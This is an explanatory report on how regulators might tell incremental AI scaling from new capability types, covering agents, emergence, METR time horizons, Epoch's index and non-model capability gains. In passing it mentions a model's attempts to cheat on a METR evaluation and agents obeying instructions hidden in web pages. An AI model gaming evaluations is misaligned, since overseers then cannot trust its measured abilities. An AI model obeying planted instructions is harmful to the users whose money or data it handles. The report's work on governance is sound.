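# Telling incremental AI scaling from new capability types, and why regulation depends on the difference

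## What the distinction is and why rules depend on it

Incremental improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a gain in how well or how cheaply AI does something it already did, such as a translation program that makes fewer mistakes or a chatbot that costs half as much to run. A new capability type is an ability or mode of operation that the writers of existing rules did not assume and that calls for different duties or tests. Regulators care about the difference because people write laws, safety tests and exemptions based on assumptions about what the technology does. A large enough change in the technology can make those assumptions wrong even though the rule's wording stays the same.

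In practice, incremental improvements and new types of capability arrive together. A company may release a version of its product that answers more accurately, works for longer without help and can also operate a web browser. Someone then has to decide whether it is an improved version of the old product or a different product.

### How a model becomes a product

Most of the AI products that concern regulators today contain a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts words across an enormous body of writing, and after each round of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make its predictions more accurate. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for giving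 correct or helpful ones, which turns a text predictor into something like an assistant.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Above this threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) is a systemic-risk model, which brings extra duties for its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market. A compute threshold is attractive because a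 company can estimate the number before training ends, and nobody has to agree first on what the model can do. Its weakness, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI at the point of use, is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's capability once the model is in use.

A trained model also needs computation while it answers or acts, which is called inference compute. A company can increase it without changing the parameters, for instance by letting the model write out longer reasoning or try a problem several times and keep the best attempt. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. When the model writes a request to search the web, the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished.

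This is why lawyers separate a model from a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the specification a computer needs to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. The standing instructions a company gives its chatbot and any database the chatbot looks things up in are therefore part of the system.

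That distinction can determine who owes which duty. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI added disclosures and the authority let the service resume, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may have remained embedded in the model, which the remedy did not address. In a Chinese case over the AlienChat app, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It did not fault the underlying model because it found that the app's own components had led the model to produce the material.

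### One model, sold twice

Suppose a company sells the same model in two products. In the first, a chatbot, a customer asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the chatbot suggests one. The customer checks the suggestion and decides whether to book it. The second product puts the model in a scaffold with a browser, an email account and a payment account. Given the same request, it compares fares, fills in the form, pays and forwards the receipt. This second product is an AI agent, a system that takes input from its surroundings and acts on them over several steps with limited human direction.

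The agent has the same parameters as the chatbot and sits on the same side of the compute threshold. Only its affordances, meaning what the model has access to, have changed. One can argue that this is an incremental improvement, since the model could already have named each click for a patient customer to carry out. But a mistake by the agent loses money, whereas a person may catch a wrong sentence from the chatbot. Testing the chatbot's answers for accuracy revealed little about whether the model would obey an instruction that a swindler had hidden in a web page. Any duty that relied on a person reading the output before anything happened has lost that check.

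These abilities could also be added in smaller steps. The browser might read pages but not submit forms, the agent might draft emails for the customer to send, and it might make payments only up to 20 euros. At some point the product becomes more than a better chatbot, but no single step obviously marks the change. Where the change falls also depends on the rule. The email account probably matters most for data protection and the payment account for payment rules, while perhaps none of these additions matters for copyright. The same release can therefore be "new", in the sense a regulator needs, under one law and routine under another.

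Tool use alone doesn't show that an AI system has a new type of capability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do, and that ordinary tool use does not change the safety assessment of the underlying model. A minority do extend what AI can do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw not yet known to the software's maker.

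A model can also improve a great deal while its access stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI safeguards could fail, makes this point and adds that tests and safeguards made for one configuration may need revision when the configuration changes. Whether they remain adequate depends on how much margin they had, what new demands the change puts on them, and how people respond. These are reasonable things to check for the flight-booking agent, and checking them doesn't require first deciding what kind of thing the agent is.

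Continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing while customers use it, is a second unclear case. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it might be something like a better memory, or it might let a model do things it previously could not, such as carry out a cyberattack. A regulator who knew only that a model used continual learning could not tell which of these applied.

The answer determines whether the existing rules still fit. If the agent is an improved chatbot, the company keeps its old test results, exemptions and list of duties, and perhaps updates a document. If it is a new type, somebody has to devise a test for it, reconsider any exemption that made sense for software that only talks, and decide whether the model's developer, the company that built the scaffold, or the customer is responsible for a wrong payment.

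### Two errors and their costs

If a regulator treats a new type of capability as more of the same, companies go on complying with the old rules, and their compliance reveals little about the new risk. Chinese regulators met this problem early. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*, their first provisions proved inadequate once generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) spread widely, and even the terminology went out of date. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT arrived.

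The opposite error is to treat a routine upgrade as new, and ordinary progress can cause it even when no one misjudges anything at the time. Maas, in LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s. Officials set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, as everyone in the industry expected, so the threshold soon covered ordinary machines. Officials had to update it six times within a decade, while the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries. Maas calls this governance misspecification, in which legislators choose a term to stand in for their goal and the term gradually stops matching it.

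In AI, this second error would mean repeated reviews and late launches for companies, longer waits for customers, and more work for the regulator's staff. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or about four a month. An agency that opened a full review for every release would probably spend most of its time on products that do familiar things slightly better. These companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, though delays can have causes other than regulation.

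Missing a new capability type and reviewing a release needlessly rarely do equal harm. Let p be the probability that a release is a new type, M the harm from missing one, and R the harm from a needless review. Treating the release as new has the lower expected harm when p > R/(R + M). If missing a new type does ten times as much harm as a needless review, the regulator should treat a release as new when p is above about 9%. If it does a hundred times as much, the threshold falls to about 1%. These ratios are only illustrative, because nobody knows M. People who expect catastrophic harm from AI will choose a very different value for it than people who mainly fear lost benefits, so they can disagree about how to treat a release even when they agree about what it does.

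The choice is also less binary than the arithmetic makes it look, since a regulator who can take a quick, low-effort first look at a release has lowered R. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends a similar approach to AI policy generally, in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the information and legal authority to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

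### Assumptions inside regulatory tools

Knowing what a rule assumes makes the first error easier to avoid. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) look for such assumptions by comparing two kinds of AI. Task-specific AI predicts one defined outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and its developers train it on past cases with known answers. General-purpose AI learns mainly by predicting missing pieces of its training data, and can then do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do. They argue that over the past decade policymakers built their tools around the task-specific kind.

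Some bills define AI in ways that don't match their requirements. New Mexico's HB 60 covers AI that generates content, yet it would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit score, which has identifiable inputs, but very little sense for a paragraph written by a chatbot. New York's A6453-B defines AI broadly enough to cover any system that makes predictions or recommendations, but its provisions on the theft of model parameters clearly concern generative systems.

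Wang and colleagues argue that testing before release is one of the tools that fail for general-purpose models. To test a credit-scoring program, an evaluator holds back some past loans, runs the program on them and counts the errors. What to measure is obvious, the range of inputs is bounded, and a second evaluator with the same data will get the same result. A general-purpose model has no such task, so evaluators use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, whose questions often don't resemble what people use the model for. Another company's later adjustments can also change the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt proposals like California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm.

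Liability law also fits general-purpose models badly. Courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm, and the developer of a general-purpose model foresees few of its eventual uses. US product law mostly spares the supplier of a sound component. This works only while a court can still identify the component in the finished product, which is hard once another company has retrained the model.

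Rules that apply to the model itself work little better. One model can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and the potential harms differ for each use. A rule meant to cover all these uses can rely on little besides technical features such as size or compute. Such a rule can miss a cheap misinformation bot and apply to a harmless climate model.

Rules about uses do carry over to new technology. A ban on discrimination in hiring, lending or housing applies whether a scoring program or a chatbot made the decision. The authors' main recommendation is to write more rules like this, which address applications and consequences regardless of technique. Their example of a rule tied to technique is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations,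 and the resulting crops had the commercial traits they wanted, fell outside the law and may be no safer.

The authors would allow technical triggers, such as compute thresholds, only as a last resort, when a rule about uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. One possible case they give is the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon.

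The paper also offers a procedure, which may be its most reusable part. A regulator lists the obstacles that keep someone with bad intentions from causing harm, works out which of them the existing rules depend on, and then checks whether AI removes any. For biological weapons, rules that depend on control of laboratories and materials probably still hold, while rules that depend on scarce knowledge are at greater risk of failing. Applying the procedure to the flight-booking agent would show that a person used to have to press "pay", an obstacle that perhaps no drafter thought to write down.

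The line between task-specific and general-purpose AI differs from the line between incremental and new AI. Under the paper's definition, a general-purpose model stays general-purpose however much it is trained later, so the chatbot and the agent fall in the same class. The paper's main recommendation also weakens the case for relying on the incremental/new distinction, because a rule against unauthorised payments applies whether or not the product that made the payment is new. That seems right wherever a law already covers the harm. It is less convincing for tests and other duties that come before release, when no harm has happened yet and a regulator has to know what to look for.

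### Whether the governance literature already uses the distinction

Hardly anyone in AI governance designs rules around this distinction under that name. Maas's review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them by the form of the AI, the path to it, its effects on society and its critical capabilities. None of these categories concerns the change from one version to the next. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes a definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This defines frontier AI by degree, so it includes a model that is slightly better at everything but excludes a modest model that acts in an unfamiliar way.

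The idea does appear in existing work, though. Wang and colleagues say they aim to distinguish matters of degree, where existing approaches still apply, from "differences in kind" that require new instruments, which is the same idea in other words. Others come close. Goemans and colleagues sort capability gains by their source, Sun and colleagues sort the parts of a product into model and system, and several proposals that *Beyond Training* reviews would classify AI by what it can do instead of by training compute. It is harder to find a procedure that an official could apply to a new release to decide whether last month's test results still count.

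## Measuring whether progress is gradual or sudden

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden jumps in AI test scores are real. For a regulator, the most useful result of that argument is probably that a smooth gain in one quantity can cause a jump in another. An official who lacks a procedure for telling new capability types from incremental improvements therefore probably can't rely on whether test scores jump or rise smoothly.

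### The dispute over emergent abilities

By 2022 researchers knew that language models get better at predicting text smoothly and predictably as training compute grows. Scores on particular tasks were less regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart, scores stay near chance until training compute reaches a certain level, then rise well above chance.

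Three-digit addition became the standard example of sudden improvement. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP. Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds aren't fixed, since better training data could produce the same ability with less compute.

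Another of their cases, the Word in Context test, shows that experts can misread a failure. A model has to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different sort of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the architectural changes they had proposed, which showed that the earlier failure was due to a lack of scale.

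*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) objected that the jumps came from the way tests were scored. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer and the test gives a point only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p then scores about p^5. At p = 0.3 the score is 0.2%, at 0.6 it is 8%, and at 0.9 it is 59%. The model's accuracy on each digit rises by the same amount in both steps, but nearly all of the improvement in its score comes in the second.

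Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring method. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. All-or-nothing scoring produced the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits, while counting the wrong digits showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models performed above chance, at rates too low for a short test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

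According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the US House Science Committee wrote that Schaeffer and colleagues' paper had "debunked" the earlier work. The paper had said only that some claimed jumps look like artefacts, and that language models may still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had also raised the scoring problem, but thought it an incomplete explanation because jumps appeared on multiple-choice tasks too, where no answer is partly correct. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. When they gave the LaMDA models credit for the probability they placed on the right option, those jumps disappeared too.

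Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared exam scores with a model's pre-training loss, its average error at predicting text. Performance rose sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level, even under the kind of graded scoring that had removed LaMDA's jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of its calculation, however the task is scored.

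*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in their random starting point had addition results that fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score. If this holds for large models, two companies could use the same training method and get models with different abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

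The scoring argument seems to explain a good part of the original evidence, but not all. Much of the strongest evidence against the argument comes from small models or purpose-built tasks, so it is still unclear how often large models have real jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are.

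### Why prediction matters more to a regulator

CSET leaves that disagreement open and asks whether someone who knows how large the next model will be can predict what it will be able to do. Regulators need the answer whichever side is right about emergence, because they have no time to prepare for a dangerous ability that nobody forecast, even if a better chart later shows that it grew smoothly.

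A finer score helps to forecast a jump only if someone devises it beforehand, and Schaeffer and colleagues devised theirs after others had found the jumps. Addition is also an easy case, because anyone can count wrong digits. CSET contrasts it with a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups spent hundreds of hours drafting biological weapons plans, some with a language model's help and some without. The model didn't seem to help, and it is hard to see what researchers could count in such plans to forecast when a model would. CSET also points out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, because a model that almost completes a task may be no more useful than one that can't do it at all.

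Explicit forecasts have a mixed record. In 2021, forecasters in a competition run by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much better. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when an ability will appear in an individual training run, but it does not claim that the method works on the largest models. The method needs a known precursor, an earlier change inside the model that signals the ability is coming, and nobody has found one for most abilities of concern. It also needs comparison runs in which the ability never appears, but the leading companies train each of their largest models only once.

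### Twenty steps in a row

The arithmetic behind the scoring dispute applies more directly to agents than to addition problems. Suppose the flight-booking agent needs 20 steps to complete a purchase, and one failed step ruins the purchase. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the purchase with probability p^20.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
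|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

An improvement from 90% to 99% reliability per step is incremental by most definitions, but on a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, it raises an agent's success rate from about one in eight to about four in five. Many customers would then give the agent a credit card, which few would have done before, and some would stop checking its bookings. A rule that relied on people supervising the agent may have worked partly because the agent was useless without supervision.

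As the last column shows, an agent with an error rate of e per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can handle. Steady proportional cuts in errors therefore produce exponential growth in task length, without a sudden jump. On any one task, though, the agent goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in a fairly short period.

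All of this assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, meaning that success at one has no bearing on the next. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that independence is untrue even for the digits of a sum, and use it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. For an agent there are several ways it can break:

- An agent may notice a mistake and undo it. If it repairs half its errors, 90% per step becomes 95% in effect, and overall success rises from 12% to 36%.
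- Failures can bunch together in hard tasks. Suppose the agent manages 99% per step on half of all airline websites and 81% on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but it completes about 42% of bookings.
- Later steps may be harder than earlier ones, since the agent has more of its own work to keep track of. This lowers the overall figure.
- A swindler who hides an instruction in a web page will aim for the step where the agent is weakest, and an average success rate says little about that.

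There is good evidence of bunching. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeatedly ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overall success rate near 50% can therefore hide many tasks that the agent does reliably, which matters if one of them is dangerous.

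### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is similar to the last column of the table but uses human working time instead of steps. METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs a model in a scaffold six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

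An agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours. The agent typically finishes several times faster than the professional, and the horizon does not mean that it can work unsupervised for two hours. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information for the update's main figures, recent models such as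 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate the time horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. If this continued, models could finish tasks of a working month by around the middle of 2027.

A regulator has reason to doubt the exact level of these numbers. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite at the time gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already noted that few tasks were left to challenge the newest models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts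 to cheat.

Errors of this size matter less for estimating dates than they appear to. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% error in the horizon shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by only about five weeks. Even a factor-of-two error shifts the date by less than four months.

A larger problem is that the horizon is measured mainly on software tasks that a computer can mark. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects the horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The November update added tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did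 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Epoch AI's index and the search for a break

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes a broader approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, using item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Examiners use the same theory to compare students who sat different papers. In a common version of it, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

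σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The overall score hides some variation between fields, since GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable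 5.2 have since taken the top two places. Hong tested both, along with four other models, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also uses the index to test whether the pace of progress has changed. It compares eight candidate curves, from a single straight line to curves that rise towards infinity. It fits each curve to the earlier scores, uses it to predict later ones, then moves the window forward by one observation and repeats the test. The best curve is the one with the smallest errors over the following six months. Judging curves by their predictions guards against choosing a complicated one merely because it can pass through every point.

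On three of the four measures Epoch tried, including METR's horizon, a pair of separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. In Epoch's data to September 2026, the top score rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for the others.

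The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data, which makes a break harder to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models easily because a computer can check the answers.

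The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis, put it at April 2024 on the index and October 2024 on METR's measure. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that METR's faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September. Inference compute increased and new training methods appeared over roughly the same period, so timing alone cannot identify the cause.

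Epoch also publishes a range in which it expects the next leading model to score, with 90% confidence. A regulator could use this range as an alarm and look closely at any model that scores above it. A rough check with Epoch's data suggests that the first reasoning models would not have set off the alarm in September 2024. When o1-mini arrived in the middle of that month, it scored 136.6, and the range for non-reasoning models was about 127 to 138. The full o1 would have set off the alarm in December, with a score of 142.7 against an upper limit of about 139. This check probably makes the alarm look better than it would have been, because Epoch calculated the range using models released as late as February 2025, and an official at the time would have had fewer data points. A three-month delay is still much shorter than the wait for the full statistical test, which Epoch published in April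 2026.

### The 2026 jumps on ARC-AGI-3 and the UK cyber ranges

Scores on individual tests rose far more abruptly in 2026 than either of these trends. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

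Two readings eight months apart can't show whether the change was sudden or fast but gradual. The general index showed nothing unusual. GPT-5.4 Pro led it in March with 158.6, and GPT-6 Astra's 166 is within the range that Epoch's trend predicts for any date from September to early December. The difference between 70.3% and 100% came from the test setup, not a new model, but someone comparing only the headline scores would mistake it for progress in training.

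The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an even sharper change on its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. Eight months later, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both models had compromised the institute's hardest range in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, although Lee places it only four points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

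One explanation is that the newer model does what the older one did, but with far fewer mistakes. Suppose a break-in takes 100 steps. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete the break-in 0.6% of the time, so ten attempts would very probably all fail and the evaluator would record a zero. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. The other explanation is that the older model lacked a particular skill and always got stuck without it. This is plausible because the institute says both Astra models did original security research during the test.

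An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by recording where each failed run stopped. Failures scattered along the chain would suggest ordinary unreliability, which more progress of the same kind will remove, so the evaluator could extrapolate from past progress. Failures all at the same point would suggest a missing ability. The first model to get past that point deserves a closer look, especially if a safeguard relied on attackers getting stuck there.

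### Trends and changes of type

How suddenly a capability improves doesn't determine whether it is new in the regulatory sense. The jump in three-digit addition was about as sudden as any on record, but it gave no one a reason to change the law. The flight-booking agent can go from 90% to 99% success per step so gradually that no release stands out, yet by the end the people who were supposed to check its work may have stopped doing so.

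Trends are most useful when a rule depends on an assumption that can be stated as a number. Suppose an exemption makes sense only while agents cannot complete more than a day's work without help. The trend in METR's time horizon gives a rough date for when agents will pass that limit, at least in software, and the agency can schedule a review before then. The agency would probably want to use a horizon measured at a success rate well below 50%, since an attacker who can try many times can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

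These measures are much less useful for noticing something that nobody thought to test. CSET makes the general point that nobody can predict capabilities they didn't think to measure. METR's original tasks all involved software or research, so a large gain in persuading people would not have changed the measured time horizon. In July 2026, Epoch introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they struggle to. A sudden gain in that ability would now show up on the benchmark, but a year earlier it might have gone unnoticed or appeared only as an unexplained improvement elsewhere.

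Tests also become less useful as models master them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. A model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 cannot score higher, even if it becomes more capable. New tests can measure further gains, but their scores don't mean the same thing as scores on the old tests. A regulator that ties a duty to a particular score therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the test changes.

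These measures also don't cover what a model has access to. METR and Epoch measure how well models perform on set tasks, in setups that an evaluator has chosen. If a company gives an existing chatbot a payment account, the chatbot's ECI score doesn't change, so an official has to ask the company to find out about the account.

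## Finding where a capability gain came from

Two products can improve by the same amount on the same test for different reasons. One developer may have trained a larger model, while another company put an old model in a better scaffold. The scaffold probably cost far less than the training, and the company may have built it after the old model's developer finished its safety tests. A regulator who asks where a gain came from, as well as how large it is, can find out whether anyone has tested the product customers now use.

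Goemans and colleagues build their analysis on this question. They call an improvement a non-model gain if it doesn't come from pre-training or standard post-training. They worry that much AI safety work is model-level governance, in which the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and chooses safeguards to match. This works only if the developer's tests reveal roughly what other people will later get the model to do.

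### Sources of gain outside the base model

Inference gain comes from using more inference compute. Early models benefited little from this until developers used reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) to make long reasoning produce better results. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that anyone can download. It performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when it used a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own candidate answers. A developer's test result therefore holds only for the amount of inference compute the developer tried, and a customer who uses more may get better results. A criminal who can't get past the safeguards on a commercial model may also get similar results from a downloadable one by running it for longer.

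Extra computation doesn't always help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job was to improve other models. On easier tests, scores rose as the agents read and wrote more text. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics test, about 14 million extra tokens of text yielded one more correct answer, which could have been due to chance. The agents had used the extra computation to refine a strategy they had already chosen.

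A systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, carefully written instructions and scaffolds, or from fine-tuning (further training) for a narrow use. Examples include Google DeepMind's bug-finding agent Big Sleep and a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in autumn 2025 and used for cyber espionage. To find such an ability before release, a developer would have to guess the best scaffold anyone will later build. Once a good design is public, others can copy it for free. Goemans and colleagues think complex scaffolds may add more as the model inside them improves, so a poor result with today's model is weak evidence about the next one.

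A systems gain can later become a model gain, because developers can train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" that has a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found that students performed worse than teachers of the same size, but larger students could narrow or close the gap. A new ability might therefore appear first in a system with a scaffold and only later in a model that needs none, so a regulator who looked only at base models would notice it late.

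Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers can't obtain, such as classified data on software flaws or secret weapons research. Tests before release can't cover this, though few people hold such assets. Goemans and colleagues admit that the size of the effect is hard to judge, but cite evidence that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. That figure comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) and is probably too high to rely on. The closest estimate in that paper is a 1,700-fold gain for Minerva, a Google model with further training on cleaned-up scientific papers. A direct comparison with a larger model shows only that the gain was more than 67-fold. The higher estimate comes from a fitted curve, and Davidson and colleagues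 say that some of the curve's results seem implausibly high. Minerva is also a poor example of asset gain, because scientific papers aren't generally a restricted asset.

Goemans and colleagues also name three sources that may matter more later. Embodiment connects a model to a robot's sensors and motors, so an error can injure someone, a risk that testing the model's text would not measure. With continual learning, a model gradually changes after evaluators have tested it. Customers could deliberately feed it harmful data, or it could accidentally lose some of its safety training. Diffusion effects come from many copies acting at once. If most trading agents in a market used the same model, a small flaw could set off a chain of bad trades, though an evaluator who tested a single agent would see nothing wrong.

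These categories overlap. Robotic hardware appears under both assets and embodiment, and a reasoning model improves partly through post-training and partly through inference compute. A more basic problem is that gains can reinforce each other. Suppose the flight-booking agent completes 20% of purchases. It completes 35% with a new model in the old scaffold, 30% with the old model in a new scaffold, and 80% with both changes. The new model adds 15 points by itself and the new scaffold adds 10, but together they add 60, so 35 points can't be attributed to either change alone. An official could still ask the company to test all four combinations, which would at least show whether testing the model alone is enough.

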